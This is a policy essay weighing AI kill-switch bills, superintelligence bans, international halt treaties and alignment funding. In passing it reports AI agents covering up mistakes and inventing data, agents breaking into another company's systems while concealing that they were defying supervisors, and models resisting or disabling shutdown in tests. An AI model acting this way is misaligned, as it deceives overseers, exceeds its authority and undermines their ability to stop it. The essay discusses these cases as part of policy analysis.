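OpenAI has also been fairly open about its failures. In mid-September, according to TheWrap, it published six reports of "concerning" incidents, in which agents covered up mistakes or presented invented data as fact. One system issued unprompted instructions to free itself from "the roles and identities that bind other chatbots".

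On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that made some of this a joint promise. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The accord resembles the arrangement Kennedy and Newsom want, but lacks the legal duty that would keep it in place if a company decided to withdraw. In October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

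The Office of Senator Sanders, in its case for a ban on superintelligence, says that none of the companies has taken "meaningful steps" to back up its words. That is too harsh, given the pauses. But the companies chose when each pause began, what it covered and when it could end, and no outsider had the job of confirming that training had stopped. None of the pauses clearly took away a model that customers were already paying for. The clearest example of a company withdrawing such a model in 2026 came in June, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the government had sent it a directive.

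## The view that no switch should be required by law

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day the government's letter arrived, though no law had required it to have a way to do so. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, says that most AI laboratories can turn their systems off, according to the Romanian outlet Antena 3's *„Adevărata problemă nu e AI-ul care acționează de unul singur”*. If he is right, a law requiring a switch would mostly make companies keep something they already have. Clark still thinks lawmakers may need to require one. The critics think such a law would do little good, or some harm.

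Few opponents of a legally required switch want no rules at all. President Trump comes closest, having dismissed calls for more AI laws as a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *Why does Bill Gates want AI laws?*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute favours what he calls permissionless innovation. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* explains this as allowing experiments unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. But Thierer also wants some federal legislation. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he told a House subcommittee that Congress "needs to act promptly".

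Most other opponents of a legally required switch favor a different rule. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wants the law to require monitoring. Sen. Rand Paul wants a committee to study the question first, and David Sacks expects product liability to keep companies careful. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner op-ed by lawyers and technologists, recommends rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

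The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, is a bipartisan alternative in the House. Giella reports that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for identifying agents and their builders, monitoring agents as they run, and revoking their access. Revoking access is one way to stop an agent, so the bill includes a limited form of off switch, though the institute's standards are normally voluntary.

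### Gates's case for monitoring

Gates told NBC on 27 September that AI systems cannot yet take over computers by themselves and escape shutdown. He is more worried about what people could do with AI. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*, reports Gates's view that AI can already help a terrorist kill hundreds of millions of people with a biological weapon, and that small groups can now attempt pathogen designs that once took a state's resources.

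A shutdown switch does little against someone who misuses a working model. Suppose someone spends three weeks asking a model how to grow and spread a virus, and each question could have come from a student. The model isn't malfunctioning, so its operators have no reason to stop it. By the time people fall ill, the attacker has had the answers for months, and turning the model off would only prevent doctors from using it. Records of what users do might have revealed the pattern in the second week. Gates wants the law to require such monitoring and says the added cost wouldn't slow development dramatically, according to Eastern Eye's *Bill Gates Issues Stark AI Warning*.

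This is a good argument for monitoring, but not really one against a switch. Giella describes Gates as wanting monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism, but EURweb's *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Cause a Billion Deaths* quotes him in the same interview as saying "I would never want to say I'm against a kill switch". The two measures also work together, since spotting the attacker in the second week is useful only if the company can then close the account. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to have that ability.

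Monitoring would probably have helped more than a switch in July, when OpenAI took a week to discover that the attackers were its own agents. But it has the same large gap as Lieu's bill, because a developer can't monitor a published model that runs on someone else's machines. It also reduces users' privacy, since a company that must record what they do will hold many of their secrets.

The first half of Gates's claim about whether the danger has arrived is hard to reconcile with the events of July, when about 700 agents broke into another company's computers without being told to. The second half is better supported, because nobody has shown that a deployed model defeated a serious attempt to stop it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says that models have already tried to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the switch, but the evidence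 of models disabling a switch comes from tests.

Even so, it doesn't follow that the law should wait. In the press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser praises the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question". The strength of his argument depends on whether a warning would give Congress enough time to act. Lieu's bill spent at least four months in committee, and if it passed, the department would still have to write the rules. If Clark is right that most laboratories already have a switch, requiring one early should cost little and could be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely to arrive soon. Gates's objection would be much stronger if switches were expensive.

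### Paul and the prescription software

When Paul blocked Sen. John Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis", according to A News. He also worried about search engines. AI is spreading into most kinds of software, so a duty that covers all AI would soon cover nearly all software. A clinic could end up legally responsible for a shutdown mechanism in a program it bought, can't modify and could simply uninstall.

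The AI Kill Switch Act avoids most of this by covering only systems that took $100 million of computing power to develop and companies that earn $500 million a year from them. A small firm that sells a prescription checker to clinics falls far below both figures. In an interview with TechTarget, one commentator calls the revenue threshold "very, very high" and says it should ease concern about everyday users of the technology.

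The example could still apply, though, because a large medical-records company might pass the revenue test with products that contain a frontier model. Officials could also use the yearly update of the definitions to bring in smaller systems, unless Congress wrote minimum thresholds into the law. How strong Paul's objection is against Kennedy's bill depends on what counts as an "advanced" model.

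Paul's complaint about procedure is stronger. He told reporters the next day that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Passing a bill by unanimous consent skips the hearings where a hospital, for example, could explain how a clause would affect it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, calls it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified, and hearings could help clarify these points.

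Paul's alternative was a group that would send recommendations to the Senate Commerce Committee. Kennedy expected this to cause delay, and recent history supports his concern. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, met lawmakers and technology executives to outline a plan for AI, but Congress has passed no guardrails on AI development since, according to Fox News. A study group whose recommendations had to go to a vote by a fixed date might satisfy both senators.

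### A false baseline of safety

Thierer would object to a mandate even if Congress drafted it perfectly. He told Reason that regulation can create a "lowest common denominator" standard, which companies try to meet but not exceed. The result would be "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies satisfying the government instead of competing on safety.

A legal requirement could easily weaken the incentive to build better switches. Today a developer that wants a hospital's business may have to show how it would stop a faulty agent, and a rival can win the contract by showing a better method. Once the law defines an adequate switch, both can say that they comply. The hospital may then stop asking, and neither developer would earn anything by spending money on a better switch. The definition will also become outdated quickly, but a certificate of compliance will reassure buyers as much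 as before.

Car safety offers some evidence for this. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers redesigned their cars and the scores rose. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs with the top score and crashed them on the passenger's side instead, and only one did equally well. Most of the makers had protected the tested side. But no law required that test, and the makers still designed for it while competing on safety, as Thierer wants companies to do.

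Cars also provide evidence against him. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, appeared on expensive cars in the mid-1990s and spread for years before the United States required it from the 2012 models onward. Federal safety standards, in place since the 1960s, evidently hadn't stopped carmakers from going beyond them. The new rule extended the system to cheaper cars whose makers had left it out.

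A legal minimum doesn't stop every company from exceeding it, but it probably affects where companies put their effort. A law that required only that a switch exist would reward companies for building the cheapest one. If regulators instead published how long each developer took to stop its agents in a surprise drill, companies would have something worthwhile to compete on. The drills would have to vary, or companies would prepare only for the situations they expected to be tested.

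Thierer's argument also assumes that companies compete on safety now, and the record is mixed. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause when no mandate existed that could have caused the change, though both it and OpenAI later paused work voluntarily. Standards are low among the businesses that use agents. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, and the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't cover most of these organisations, but the figures don't suggest that the market produces high standards on its own.

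### When everyone depends on one model

The clinic probably won't have to build a switch, but it could lose its prescription software when somebody else uses one. If the software relies on a frontier model to answer questions, it stops working when the model does. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio tells ITPro that work built around a model "could be disrupted overnight". Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, thinks smaller companies are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same frontier models. Both men work for security vendors, but the June directive supports what they say, because customers lost two models for 18 days with almost no warning.

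The danger comes from many organisations depending on the same model. Suppose ten hospitals each use a model that is unavailable one day in a hundred. If they all use different models, which fail independently, the chance that all ten lose theirs on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or practically zero. If they all use the same model, all ten lose it on the same day three or four times a year. Each hospital loses the same number of days on average either way, but in the second case the hospitals can't send patients to one another.

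A hospital that can switch to a second, independent model would lose both on only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Barlet recommends having such alternatives, and Guccione recommends a list of which critical tasks depend on which model. The second model has to be independent, though, because a customer who used Mythos 5 as the backup for Fable 5 would have lost both in June. A small clinic may not be able to afford to test its software on two models.

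If officials turned off a model to stop an AI-driven attack, they could also hinder the defense, because security teams using the same model would lose it too. After the July breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for broad access to AI "for every defender, everywhere".

Models and the services around them also fail for ordinary reasons. Giella describes outages in November that affected email, air travel and banking, which officials concluded were not a cyberattack. A company that has prepared for such failures is already mostly prepared for a shutdown order. The law would also add disruption only when the developer wouldn't have shut the model down anyway, and a developer that finds its model attacking hospitals presumably would. The law might even reduce disruption by requiring narrower controls, such as suspending a single account.

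A more awkward problem is that businesses afraid of losing their model could move to an open-weight one on their own machines, where an order to the developer could not turn it off. If many did so, the threat of shutdowns would leave the country with more AI that no switch could turn off.

### Attacks on the switch

The Washington Examiner op-ed argues that a kill switch would "invite new risks and dangers" for critical infrastructure. An attacker who gained control of the switch could disable every service that depends on a model without breaking into any of them. Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because people feared it would create a single point of failure. They also feared for free speech, as Thierer does today.

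If most developers can already turn their models off, attackers already have a shutdown mechanism to target. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would carry out a shutdown order itself, so the government would not have its own switch. The bill would give attackers a new way to deceive the company, by forging an order. Companies can guard against this by checking a digital signature and requiring two employees to approve the shutdown. Each check slows an emergency stop, but the delay seems manageable.

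### Competition with China

Thierer also worries that American companies would fall behind. He told Reason that "American law does not govern Chinese systems". Reason compares the bill to the rules on commercial drones. The United States demanded years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. Thierer adds that drones deliver blood to remote villages in Africa but are not allowed to do so in America.

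That comparison would fit a law that required developers to get permission before releasing a model, but the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require this. Chinese regulators can also order developers to suspend a service, and Gates expects China to want mandatory monitoring too. Mark Beall thinks the bill would speed American companies up, because "brakes are the reason cars go fast". This is plausible but untested. Some foreign customers may avoid a model that the US government can turn off, though they have known since June that it can do so without the bill.

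### If the duty covers only a few developers

If Congress limited the requirement to the half-dozen companies with the most capable models, and officials couldn't extend it, Paul's objection about doctors would no longer apply, nor would any worry about start-ups. Gates's doubt about whether the danger has arrived would remain, but it is a weak reason to exempt six rich companies from a fairly cheap precaution.

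The false baseline would remain a problem at the companies whose safety work is most important, but a regulator watching six companies could vary its drills far more than one watching thousands. Thierer's point about China would also still apply, since these are the American companies in the race. A narrow duty would do least to reduce dependence on a single model. The few developers it covered would have the most customers, so a clinic that relies on one of their models would be no safer from a sudden shutdown than under a broad law.

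## The view that development should slow or stop first

Lieu, Kennedy and Newsom disagree about who should control a shutdown switch, but all three assume it would work. Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, don't want to rely on that assumption. In September 2026 they introduced a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. The bill would also pause the development of advanced models until a new federal department has written safety rules.

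Advocates of slowing or stopping development argue that a sufficiently capable system may prevent its own shutdown, and that nobody can yet show that a particular system would not. They conclude that the reliable time to stop such a system is before anyone builds it.

### Who rejects which premise

The first premise is about a later system that could reach its own off switch or copy its weights to machines its developer doesn't control. Bill Gates thinks today's systems cannot yet escape shutdown, which may be right but doesn't contradict the premise.

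People who would rely on outside testing, including Newsom's advisers, in effect reject the second premise, because they think evaluators can learn enough about a model before its release. This is fairly plausible for present models, because the developer still controls the machines and a shutdown drill can show that the off switch works. It is less plausible for a system that hides what it is doing. In their messages during the July attack, OpenAI's agents acknowledged that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions and tried to conceal it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

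Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the second premise in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem since the 2000s. They argue that researchers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to escape, but the methods then have to work on the first system strong enough to escape. If the methods fail, researchers may not get a second attempt.

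Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the risk that stopping removes outweighs the benefits it gives up. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, denies that it does. Its president, Daniel Castro, expects more capable AI to speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. Suppose that going ahead brings benefits worth *B* but carries a probability *p* of an irreversible loss *L*. Stopping is better if *pL* is greater than *B*. If *L* is the end of humanity, a very small *p* is enough. This persuades some people, but others distrust it because someone with a frightening enough story could use the same argument against almost any technology. Defending the argument therefore requires evidence that *p* isn't negligible, and the evidence so far concerns much smaller failures.

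President Trump rejects a different assumption, that a system the United States declines to build won't be built elsewhere.

If the argument is right, Congress is badly suited to act on it. Stanciuc quotes Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." A law passed after a system had prevented its own shutdown would come too late to stop that system.

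### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing it. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Their press release three weeks later, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also include systems capable of disempowering humanity. Neither specifies whether human performance means that of an average person or of the best specialist in each field. If it means an average person's, the ban might apply quite soon.

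In an interview transcribed by Grabien, Casar describes superintelligence differently from the press release, as AI that goes "beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". His description fits the argument better. If researchers one day proved that a superhuman system would accept shutdown, the permanent ban would still cover that system even though the argument no longer applied to it. A 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, avoids this problem by calling for a prohibition until there is both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably and strong public support.

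The temporary pause would affect companies much sooner. According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, it applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 1047 set its threshold ten times higher. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would cover a new model trained with the same amount. A modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs about $17 million, roughly a sixth of the threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act.

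Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. The pause would not affect most specialised models. Training ESM3, a large model for designing proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations in 2024, a tenth of the threshold. This answers part of Castro's objection, but it doesn't address general models that could help with research of every kind.

A threshold based on computing power suits the argument because a developer knows how much it will use before training starts, but learns what the model can do only afterwards. The bill would also make companies submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban on superintelligence is harder to apply in advance, since nobody can confirm that a system is superintelligent until it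 exists. One of the new department's duties would be to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes that people could still destroy it.

The pause would last until the cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written its rules, which could take years. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of its founding law in 2002, but it mostly combined existing agencies, and no comparable set of agencies exists for AI.

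The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, adds subverting shutdown commands. Taken literally, the ban could cover models already on sale, since several of them subverted shutdown in Palisade's experiments. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would instead supervise the removal of such capabilities. But nobody could confirm that the removal worked without a way to show that a model would accept shutdown.

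Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would let the department order potentially dangerous systems to be taken off the internet, modified or disabled. The bill is best known for its ban, but this is also one of the broadest shutdown powers before Congress. It goes further than the AI Kill Switch Act, which allows an order only after an incident.

Under the bill, company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could forfeit its intellectual property and assets. It could also be forcibly dissolved and lose its charter, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*). No company could treat dissolution as a business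 expense, as the largest ones could with the fines in Lieu's bill. But a government might hesitate to dissolve a company whose models run in hospitals and banks, so executives would probably find the threat of prison more credible.

The bill is unlikely to pass the present Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the next Congress. Democrats will still be four short of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster, and Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Some likely allies are also holding back. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports Lieu's bill, praised the sponsors but called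 for "a more measured approach".

Lawmakers may already be developing a more moderate version. Casar says his bill targets recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is revising the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement without banning it.

### An international off switch

A national ban leaves every other country free to continue, so MIRI's researchers want the ability to halt AI development everywhere. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher call this ability an "off switch". They mean the technical, legal and institutional machinery that governments would need to restrict dangerous AI development and deployment across borders. Using it would be a separate decision, so a government that isn't yet worried about AI could help build the off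 switch.

Scher and colleagues followed this with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to put a halt into effect. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ and let inspectors monitor them. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip from 2022, would have to be kept in a declared facility.

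The two limits work together. Sixteen H100s running continuously at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each would take about five years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. Breaking that limit in a reasonable time would take many more chips than the treaty allows outside monitored facilities.

The coalition would set up a technical body to verify compliance by tracking chips and checking their use, with inspections and information from members' intelligence services. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. The research ban would be much harder to enforce, because people can develop useful ideas without a data centre.

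A state that refused to join would face trade restrictions first. If it went ahead with dangerous development, the members could sabotage its facilities or, as a last resort, attack them. This threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous, so the agreement depends on both the United States and China wanting it. Scher and colleagues thought their plan was technically sufficient at the time but acknowledged that governments lacked the political will to adopt it.

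### Buying time for safety research

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, asks for much less. It also calls for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and for global cooperation, and warns that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". *Pacing the Frontier*, a staff letter, likewise seeks time for safety research instead of a ban. Others in the industry want the ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill because superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and "we shouldn't be playing such games".

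In Amodei's version of this view, nobody can yet show that a powerful system is safe to build, but research can solve this problem while development continues more slowly. Suppose a system that could prevent its own shutdown is 12 months away at the current pace, and researchers need 18 months to learn how to make it accept shutdown. Halving the pace would give them enough time, because the system would then be 24 months away. If they need four years, halving the pace would only delay the failure, and a halt would be safer. Nobody knows how long either will take, and a slowdown helps only if researchers use the extra time well.

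Sanders answers that someone racing towards a cliff doesn't "just ease up on the gas pedal". Easing up is reasonable for a driver who can see the edge. Tests for shutdown resistance are supposed to show where the danger begins, but under the second premise they can't be trusted to do that.

Coordinating on pace could also break competition law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. This part of Amodei's plan would therefore probably need permission from governments. Embedding evaluators doesn't require permission, which may be why Anthropic and OpenAI have committed only to that.

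### Would rivals stop, and could anyone check?

Landes warns that an American pause without a parallel international agreement could let adversaries gain ground without reducing the danger. One reply is that winning the race is worth little if the winner can't control the AI it builds. This is a good reply to someone who accepts that control might fail, but it won't persuade a government that doesn't. Another reply is that rivals learn a great deal from the leader's models, so a pause by the leader would slow them somewhat, though it wouldn't stop them for long.

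Some AI company leaders say they would pause development if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and that Amodei said much the same in February. If they mean it, they mainly need assurance that the others have paused, which inspections could provide. If a company or country would prefer to continue while its rivals stopped, inspections would only reveal the cheating, so the agreement would also need penalties.

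Casar says that some critics, including people in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home before there is an international agreement. His bill would start the pause without waiting for one, and have the new department work with the State Department on agreements abroad. Sanders's earlier bill to halt construction of AI data centres would put more pressure on other countries by restricting exports of advanced chips to those without comparable safety laws.

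The United States and China have so far agreed to something much smaller. On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel could be very useful in an emergency. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, for example, Washington could use it to tell Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. But the channel deals with incidents after they begin and doesn't limit the AI systems either country trains. Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would go much further.

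The draft treaty would require inspectors to keep track of chips in groups as small as seventeen, and the American record on knowing where chips are is poor. Lau and colleagues recount that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce did not issue a rule to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres until 16 November. By May, it had also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then.

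Export controls are harder to enforce than a treaty would be, though, because the buyers have strong reasons to hide. Under a treaty, China would have agreed to inspections, and a data centre large enough to train a frontier model uses too much electricity to hide easily. Old chips and small sites would be harder to monitor.

A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken with time. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, 27 months from now a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁵ today. The treaty's ban on research is meant to slow this decline, and governments could also keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more chips and more ordinary users under inspection. If neither measure worked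 well, the halt would become a delay of a few years, which is roughly what Amodei is asking for.

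## The view that funding alignment research should come first

A slowdown gives safety researchers more time, but it doesn't fund their work. Amodei would delay the arrival of a system that could prevent its own shutdown. Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the software company AE Studio, would instead put much more money into alignment research so that researchers learn sooner how to make such a system accept shutdown.

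People who hold this view think a shutdown switch stops a system without fixing the cause of its behavior. If an engineer stops the coding agent and restarts it the next morning, the same model runs with the same tendencies. A shutdown order is easy to carry out if the model accepts it, and rarely needed if the model stays within its permissions. Better training might also have prevented the July breach.

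### Rosenblatt's case that alignment pays

*Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025) addressed policymakers in Washington in February 2025, three months before Palisade reported its first shutdown results. Rosenblatt agrees with David Sacks that trying to slow AI is like ordering the tides to stop. He complains that policymakers hear "safety" and assume it means extra cost and a weaker product. He thinks alignment usually makes the product better, because a model that reliably does what people want is worth more to them.

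His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Researchers developed RLHF partly to make models less harmful, and the big laboratories adopted it because it made models much better at following instructions. He also cites ten more recent papers. In one, researchers trained a model to criticise wrong answers instead of copying right ones, and it improved at mathematics with only about 50,000 examples.

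These examples undermine the idea that safety always reduces performance, which is all he claims for them, but they are weaker evidence about shutdown. As he describes them, the papers mostly measure accuracy, reasoning and helpfulness, and none tests whether a model allows itself to be shut down. The laboratories whose models resisted shutdown in Palisade's experiments already used RLHF or something close to it. Customers pay for agents that finish their tasks, and a strong tendency to finish tasks is the most likely cause of the resistance.

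If alignment makes money, Rosenblatt has to explain why anyone other than the companies that profit should pay for it. One reason is that competitors can copy published research. Suppose it costs $30 million to develop a method that makes agents stop reliably, and the method is worth $10 million to each of six developers. Together they would gain $60 million, but no single company would spend $30 million to gain $10 million. Rosenblatt's own answer is that funders keep backing the same few directions, so unusual ideas go unfunded even when one success would repay many failures. He wants government to make the kind of large, risky bets that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is known for.

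His company, AE Studio, stands to gain from such spending. It takes part in *AICRAFT*, a DARPA-funded programme in which researchers propose alignment ideas and receive a report on a pilot test. The most promising pilots can be extended for three months. This interest is a reason to check his examples, which are mostly accurate but limited in what they show.

AE Studio's position has since become bolder. Its *Media & writing* sums up a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article with the line that winning the AI race and making AI safe "are the same problem". The two problems overlap a good deal, but a company can win customers with a model that resists shutdown one time in a thousand.

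### Counting the money

Britain runs one of the largest public programmes for alignment research, the Alignment Project, which its AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. In the UK government's announcement, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". In February 2026 AISI added £12 million and named the first 60 grants, which brought the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. Some of the money is private. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers.

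In 2024, another British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), announced Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to find mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. ARIA also supports the Alignment Project, so adding the two budgets may count some money twice.

Canada gave its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years when it set up the institute in November 2024. Part of this money pays for a research programme on the safety of advanced AI in general at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

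American public funding is more scattered. In 2023 the National Science Foundation, in partnership with a private philanthropy, awarded $10.9 million for research on safe machine learning. The Federation of American Scientists later urged the White House to make AI assurance and security a research priority. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 partly did so, recommending a DARPA-led programme on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work internally.

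Private investment in AI far exceeds American public spending on AI research of every kind. Lawfare cites an estimate that companies invest roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar the government allocates to the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power. It adds that federal spending on non-defence AI research is about a tenth of the $32 billion a year that a national commission recommended reaching by 2026.

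The largest single grant came from philanthropy. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as funders of research into whether AI could threaten humanity. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In July 2026, Coefficient promised $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit founded a month earlier. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Of that sum, $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and need for computing power, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient also funds Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated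 the July breach, with a $36 million grant.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could outspend all of them. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. The foundation gave away only about $41 million that year, but it had started the year with about $14 million on hand and gained its present stake in the autumn. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report, says the foundation has approved $1 billion of grants in the past eight months and paid out several hundred million.

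Most of the OpenAI Foundation's announced funding is not for alignment. The foundation's chair, Taylor, writes in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the first $1 billion is for disease research, jobs, community programmes and what he calls AI resilience. A longer-term commitment of $25 billion covers disease research and resilience together. Zaremba, who heads the resilience programme, reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Model safety is one of its four areas, alongside biological threats, cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people.

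Zaremba's reason for dividing the money is a serious objection to putting alignment first. He helped found OpenAI and recalls that its early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". Electricity became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, building codes and independent testing, and people did not wait to finish one of these before starting on the next.

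| Source of money | Amount | Period | Is it all for alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | £27 million | First round, 2025–26 | Yes, broadly defined |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Several years from 2024 | Mostly |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | No, AI safety in general |
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution | $160 million, part conditional | From 2026 | Yes |
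| Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research | $36 million | Current in September 2026 | Partly; Redwood also studies how to contain models that may be misaligned |
| OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants | Over $130 million | In preparation during 2026 | No, one area of four |

These commitments total a little under $500 million. That sum overstates alignment funding in some ways, since it includes money for other subjects and covers several years. But it leaves out many smaller grants and what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams, which is probably the largest amount. OpenAI says it invests "heavily" in this research, but its announcement of support for the British fund doesn't give a figure.

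Projections for 2026 imply that OpenAI would spend the whole $500 million in just over two days. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that the company would spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, largely because of computing costs. The same report forecasts that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and total spending of around $80 billion, or $220 million a day. The comparison isn't quite fair, because most of OpenAI's money goes on running a business, and research that needs no giant training runs is far cheaper.

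### Who controls each kind of funding

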